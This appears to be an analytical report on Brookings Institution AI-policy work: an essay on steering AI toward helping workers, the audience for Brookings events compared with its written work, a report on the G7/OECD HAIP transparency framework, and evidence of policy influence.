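The essay's main example is aircraft mechanics, whose median pay was $79,000 in 2024. One imaginary AI tool tells an untrained person which screw to turn, so airlines no longer need to pay for a mechanic's knowledge. A second helps trained mechanics diagnose rare faults and learn faster, but it may also let beginners compete with experienced colleagues. A third trains mechanics to maintain spacecraft. Only the third is almost entirely good for workers, because hardly anyone maintains spacecraft yet.

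New work of this kind has been important in the past. Acemoglu and colleagues cite an estimate that more than six in ten American workers in 2018 worked in specialties that did not exist in 1940.

They think companies underinvest in such tools for several reasons. Managers may prefer automation because it weakens workers' bargaining position, even when it lowers productivity. The big AI developers already know how to build and sell automation, and start-ups build what those developers will buy. The essay has nine suggestions for changing this:

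- Use the government's role as a buyer in health care and education. Public insurance pays 43 percent of US health spending.
- Hire AI experts into government.
- Direct research grants toward AI that works well with people.
- Offer prizes. Johnson's example was the $1 million that the Pentagon's research agency offered in 2004 for a self-driving car.
- Tax hiring and training no more heavily than equipment and software.
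- Enforce antitrust law against the dominant AI companies.
- Give workers, including through unions, a say in how employers use AI.
- Give people legal rights over the expertise that companies use to train AI.
- Loosen licensing rules, so that a nurse with good tools could do more of what doctors do.

### What changed between 2024 and 2026?

Acemoglu had already mentioned taxes, industry structure and prizes in 2024, but declined to go into detail. The larger change is a stricter test of whether AI helps workers. In 2024 he and Wald both described the goal as "augmentation", or helping workers do their jobs. Under the 2026 definition, a tool that only makes people faster at what they already do may not help them, because higher output can push down the price of their work. The nine leave out one of his 2024 ideas, which was for technology leaders to agree in advance to a wealth tax if AI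 made inequality worse than they predicted.

His own predictions have a mixed record. In 2024 he expected no massive effects on jobs within two years and thought that everyone would still be "bemoaning" the lack of augmentation. That was about right. At a follow-up event on March 10, 2026, the banker Peter Orszag said AI had not yet affected the labor market very much but would increasingly do so, according to the Hamilton Project's *Event recap—AI + work* (2026) of his remarks. (The workforce-data panel a month later found the effects similarly hard to see.)

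Acemoglu also gave "zero probability" to AI making a scientific breakthrough, at least given the state of knowledge in 2024. As a forecast, this was badly wrong, since AI has since solved famous open problems in mathematics. He argued that people would still have to run the experiments, which may be true for drugs and materials, but a mathematical proof doesn't need experiments.

That mistake matters for the 2026 argument by Acemoglu and colleagues, which depends on AI remaining unreliable. They argue that an automation tool has to be nearly flawless, while a tool that assists an expert, such as a stethoscope, can be useful despite many faults. They therefore expect AI to be better at collaborating with people than at replacing them, and they call AGI a distant goal but don't rule it out. If the systems become reliable enough, Susskind's freckle problem will apply to many more jobs. Susskind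 did not take part in the February discussion. All three panelists had written the essay together, and the Hamilton Project's *Event recap—AI + work* (2026) records no objection from the moderator, Natasha Sarin of Yale.

The three raised doubts of their own. Acemoglu said that steering would fail if everyone left it to the government, and that researchers in the industry would have to change their priorities. Autor spoke of steering AI only "modestly". In the essay, they compare an AI assistant that guides custodians through their work with the app that Amazon uses to manage its delivery drivers. They guess that the technology is much the same and that only the employer's intention differs, and they admit they can't predict which use will prevail. They also concede that there is no authoritative estimate of how much AI investment goes to automation. Their central complaint about the market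 seems plausible, but it therefore rests largely on anecdotes.

Kelly's training plan avoids some of this difficulty because it doesn't depend on predicting what a given tool will do. He said unions already train people well but need money to train more, and he pointed to Arizona's new semiconductor factories, which are struggling to find workers. He noted that higher productivity has historically created more jobs, which conflicts with the forecasts of mass unemployment. He said of people who claim to know which will happen, "I think they're probably lying".

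## How do the recordings compare with Brookings' written work?

Far more people open a page on the Brookings website than watch a Brookings event live, and Brookings gives its written work most of the credit when it describes its influence on AI policy. But the totals exaggerate the gap in attention, partly because Brookings publishes about eight pieces of writing for every public event.

### The audience in numbers

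Brookings' *Annual Report 2022* (2022) reports 55 million website views and 130,000 event views. Each page load counts as a website view, whether or not anyone reads the page. Brookings' *2023 Annual Report* (2023), which covers July 2022 to June 2023, reports fewer website views and many more event views.

| Annual report | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public events | 197 | 216 | 186 |
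| Event views | 130,000 | 193,000 | 96,597 (live only) |
| Views per event | about 660 | about 890 | about 520 |
| Website views | 55 million | 46 million | no figure found |
| Website views per event view | about 420 | about 240 | – |

The 2024 figures are second-hand and unverified because no copy of that year's report was found. They also include 6,068 people who attended in person, or about 33 per event.

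Brookings doesn't define "event views" in either of the earlier reports. In 2023 it attributed a 48 percent rise in total event views to a 46 percent rise in live views, meaning views while an event is under way, so the two measures are probably almost the same. If so, the totals leave out nearly everyone who watches a panel on YouTube a week later.

It would also mean the live audience halved between the 2023 and 2024 reports, just after Brookings announced an all-time high. A fall that steep is possible, but a change in counting method could also explain it.

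Live audiences varied widely between events. More than 1,000 people watched the 2022 Knight Forum on Geopolitics live, and guests the following year included Jerome Powell, chair of the Federal Reserve. A few events like these raise the average, so the typical AI panel may well have had a smaller live audience than the average in the table.

The biggest live audience in Brookings' 2022 report was for a Twitter Space, a live audio conversation on the social network, rather than a webcast. More than 57,000 people listened to Brookings senior fellows there on the day Russia invaded Ukraine. That is over two-fifths of the year's total event views. The news that day helped, and so did holding the discussion where people were already following the war.

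### How far can the ratio be trusted?

The 240-to-1 ratio compares the whole website with 216 events. Brookings also released 1,363 commentaries and 356 research reports that year. If those 1,719 pieces had received all 46 million website views, they would have averaged about 26,800 each, 30 times the average for an event.

Even 30 is too high, because the website views also include the home page, staff biographies and many years of older work. They also include the event pages, so a person who watches a webcast through the Brookings site probably adds to both totals.

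View counts also don't measure how long people stay, and Brookings has published no figures for this. A website view can last a few seconds, while an event often lasts an hour or two. If the average website view lasted one minute and the average event view lasted 30, the average event would get about 26,800 minutes of attention, and the average new piece of writing would get at most about the same. Both durations are invented, and different ones could put either format ahead, so this is not evidence that events do as well as papers. But a ratio of hundreds to one is compatible with fairly equal attention for each piece.

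According to Brookings, more than 83 percent of the website's visitors that year were new. Many of them presumably came from a search engine for a single page and left. Someone who watches a webcast live has to hear about it beforehand and keep the time free, so the live audience is smaller but probably more interested.

Podcasts fall in between. Brookings counted 577,393 downloads in the same year and released 128 episodes, or about 4,500 downloads per new episode. That is five times the average for an event, but downloads of older episodes inflate the podcast figure, and some people never play what they download.

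Newsletters reach more people again. In 2024 Brookings had 190,000 subscribers, who opened its newsletters 15.9 million times, or about 165 openings for every live view. (Some e-mail programs load messages automatically, which can count as an opening.)

Later audience totals are hard to find. Brookings' *2025 Annual Report* (2025) has no page of audience figures. In it, Brookings' president, Cecilia Rouse, writes that the institution now uses analytics to learn "where that reach is translating into impact". Impact is more useful to measure than page loads, but the report doesn't include the measurements. Brookings' tax return for the year to June 2025, *Return of Organization Exempt From Income Tax*, mentions events in its descriptions of several research programs but gives no audience totals.

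### Other think tanks on YouTube

Brookings has a middling YouTube following for a think tank of its size and fame. Its 161,000 subscribers placed it eleventh in tubics' December 2025 table.

| Channel | Subscribers, December 2025 |
|---|---|
| Hoover Institution | 1.1 million |
| Center for Strategic and International Studies | 355,000 |
| Council on Foreign Relations | 316,000 |
| American Enterprise Institute (AEI) | 223,000 |
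| Brookings Institution | 161,000 |
| Hudson Institute | 134,000 |
| Atlantic Council | 119,000 |
| Carnegie Endowment | 72,000 |
| RAND | 37,000 |

The channel was growing slowly. An earlier version of the table, from September 2025, listed Brookings at 159,000 subscribers, so the channel gained roughly 2,000 in three months (tubics rounds to the nearest thousand). No newer count was found.

Hoover's lead may be largely due to *Uncommon Knowledge*, its long-running interview show. People subscribe to a show because they expect another episode like the last one. A channel that moves from bank regulation to Pakistani politics to AI gives them less reason to subscribe.

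AEI is the most useful comparison because it is ahead of Brookings on some measures and far behind on others. It had 9.7 million page views in 2024, according to an e-mail to supporters from its president, Robert Doar. Brookings had almost five times as many in the year to June 2023. But AEI had more YouTube subscribers and more newsletter subscribers (296,000 against 190,000). Brookings' advantage is in its website, and so mostly in written material.

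Subscriber counts are a poor guide to who watches the AI events. Brookings joined YouTube on July 16, 2007, according to the profile on the archived 2012 copy of its channel, so the total built up over 18 years. Some people may have subscribed years ago for another subject and never come back. The total may also leave out people who subscribed only to the old Creative Lab channel. The average of 520 live views in 2024 is about 0.3 percent of the later subscriber count, though some of those viewers probably watched on the Brookings website.

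View counts for the individual AI recordings would settle much of this, but none were found. YouTube normally shows the count beside each video, so readers can check a particular recording, and it helps to note the date because the count keeps rising. The 2012 copy of the channel shows one count, for a podcast video about Afghanistan that had 13 views 21 hours after Brookings posted it.

### A report and its event

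In January 2026, Brookings released a report on AI transparency and held a public event about it the next day. The report and event are useful for comparing what each format can do.

Both were about the HAIP Reporting Framework. The G7, a group of large advanced economies, launched the Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) at its May 2023 summit in response to the spread of generative AI. The OECD, an organization of mostly wealthy countries, opened the reporting framework in February 2025. Organizations that develop advanced AI describe how they manage its risks, and the OECD publishes their full answers under their names. It published the first round in April 2025. In announcing the event, Brookings (2026) said the aims are to make organizations easier to compare and to spread good practices.

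Taking part is voluntary, and the OECD warns that it doesn't count as compliance with any other framework. A company that submits a report still has to meet its legal duties elsewhere.

*The HAIP reporting framework* (Bogen, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) assessed the first round. Its ten authors came from Brookings and the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights nonprofit. They included Cameron Kerry, Joshua Meltzer and Elham Tabassi, who all took part in events described earlier.

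In an appendix, Bogen and colleagues list each submission with its page count, a link, and the organization's country and size. The Japanese company ABEJA submitted 10 pages, Hitachi 18 and Amazon 23. Length is a poor guide to quality, but it gives some idea of how hard the answers could be to compare.

The report was favorable overall, according to a summary by the Mexican university UDLAP. The scheme encourages transparency and shared learning, and with changes it could do more for comparability and accountability. Its recommendations included opening the scheme to more countries in the HAIP Friends Group, which supports the process, and keeping a stable core of questions while adding modules that can change with the technology. The second idea seems right because a fixed questionnaire would soon be out of date in this field, though each change to a module makes answers harder to compare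 from year to year.

The event on January 22 was part of the run-up to an AI summit in India. Brookings planned two and a half hours, as follows:

- 5 minutes of welcome
- 15 minutes for the Indian ambassador, Vinay Mohan Kwatra, on his country's priorities
- 20 minutes for the authors to present the report
- 40 minutes for a panel of government officials, international organizations and civil society
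- 40 minutes for a panel of companies
- 10 minutes on NIST's "Zero Drafts" project, an early step toward standards for documenting AI models

The remaining 20 minutes were in two short slots, one between the panels and one at the end.

More than half of the planned time went to two panels on the report's subject, and less than a seventh to the report itself. Anyone who wants the recommendations will get them faster and more completely from the report than from the recording. A table of submissions isn't useful when read aloud, and the links let readers check what each company wrote.

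The panels served a different purpose from the report. A voluntary scheme depends on companies being willing to fill in the forms and on governments caring about the answers, and both groups were due to speak. Their remarks are in Brookings' transcript, *On the Road to the India AI Impact Summit* (2026), which is automated, like those of the other 2026 events. A careful reader would start with the report and then go to the panels for objections to it.

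An updated framework came out in May 2026, alongside a meeting of G7 technology ministers and four months after the report recommended changes. No evidence was found that the report prompted the update, and the OECD may have been planning a revision anyway. The G7 leaders met in France in June, with executives from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind as guests. The leaders' official texts did not mention the Hiroshima process, according to Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*.

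### Which has more influence on policy?

On the public evidence, the written work does. The AI chapter of the 2025 annual report is largely a list of documents that cite Brookings papers:

- The *International AI Safety Report 2025*, an expert assessment chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, cites an article by Chinasa Okolo, then a CTI fellow, on AI in poorer countries. It also cites work by Alex Engler, another former fellow, on open-source software.
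- The House of Representatives' bipartisan AI task force cited Okolo and Marie Tano in December 2024 on the gig workers who label training data, and Engler on how government agencies should report their use of AI.
- The Congressional Research Service, which advises Congress, drew on Okolo's work in June 2025.
- The Federal Communications Commission cited Darrell West in July 2024 when it proposed disclosure rules for AI-generated political ads.

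These are real signs of use, but they vary in strength. Okolo also contributed three sections to the AI safety report, so that citation may not show that her article persuaded anyone new. The FCC cited West in a proposal rather than a final rule. And a citation shows that somebody found a paper useful, but not that it changed a decision.

The chapter contains no claim that a recorded public event on AI had any influence. It includes a photograph of Ryan Hass, the China Center's director, in conversation with Representative Jim Himes, but no account of what resulted from the conversation. The report came out too early to cover the 2026 events, so their absence from it is not evidence that they lacked influence.

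Brookings still credits discussion with the most dramatic result in this chapter. In November 2024 Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Brookings writes that the agreement "drew heavily on ideas developed in the dialogue" between its foreign policy scholars and Tsinghua University. That account comes from a Brookings publication that also thanks its donors, and officials on both sides had their own reasons to want such a statement. If the account is broadly right, though, several years of discussion among specialists achieved more than any of the cited papers. Brookings doesn't connect the dialogue with any public webcast, and people tend to speak more freely without one.

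Events may also influence policy through the papers that follow them. In May 2024 Brookings held a public event on sanctions against Russia with Daleep Singh, a deputy national security adviser, which laid the groundwork for a series of papers that July, according to the 2025 report. An official who later used one of those papers would cite the paper, not the event. The same could happen with AI, so citation counts probably understate the influence of events.

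Outside Brookings, the trade press has given the AI events most of their coverage, including the MeriTalk and Broadband Breakfast reports. The April 2026 AI Index event also prompted an *A view from DC* column by Cobun Zweifel-Keegan for IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. He opened with the Brookings event but called it one stop in "an ongoing roadshow" by the Stanford team. The news in his column, including a 17 percent rise in AI governance jobs in 2025, came from the Index itself, which readers could have consulted without the event. No government document citing a recording of a Brookings AI event was found.

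Senator Kelly's March 2026 appearance seems the most likely of the events to have affected legislation, but it could at most have changed the details of the bill he introduced six months later. He had already published his plan the previous fall, as the Brookings Institution noted on the event page, and the bill's drafters would probably have had to answer questions like Josh Rudolph's anyway.
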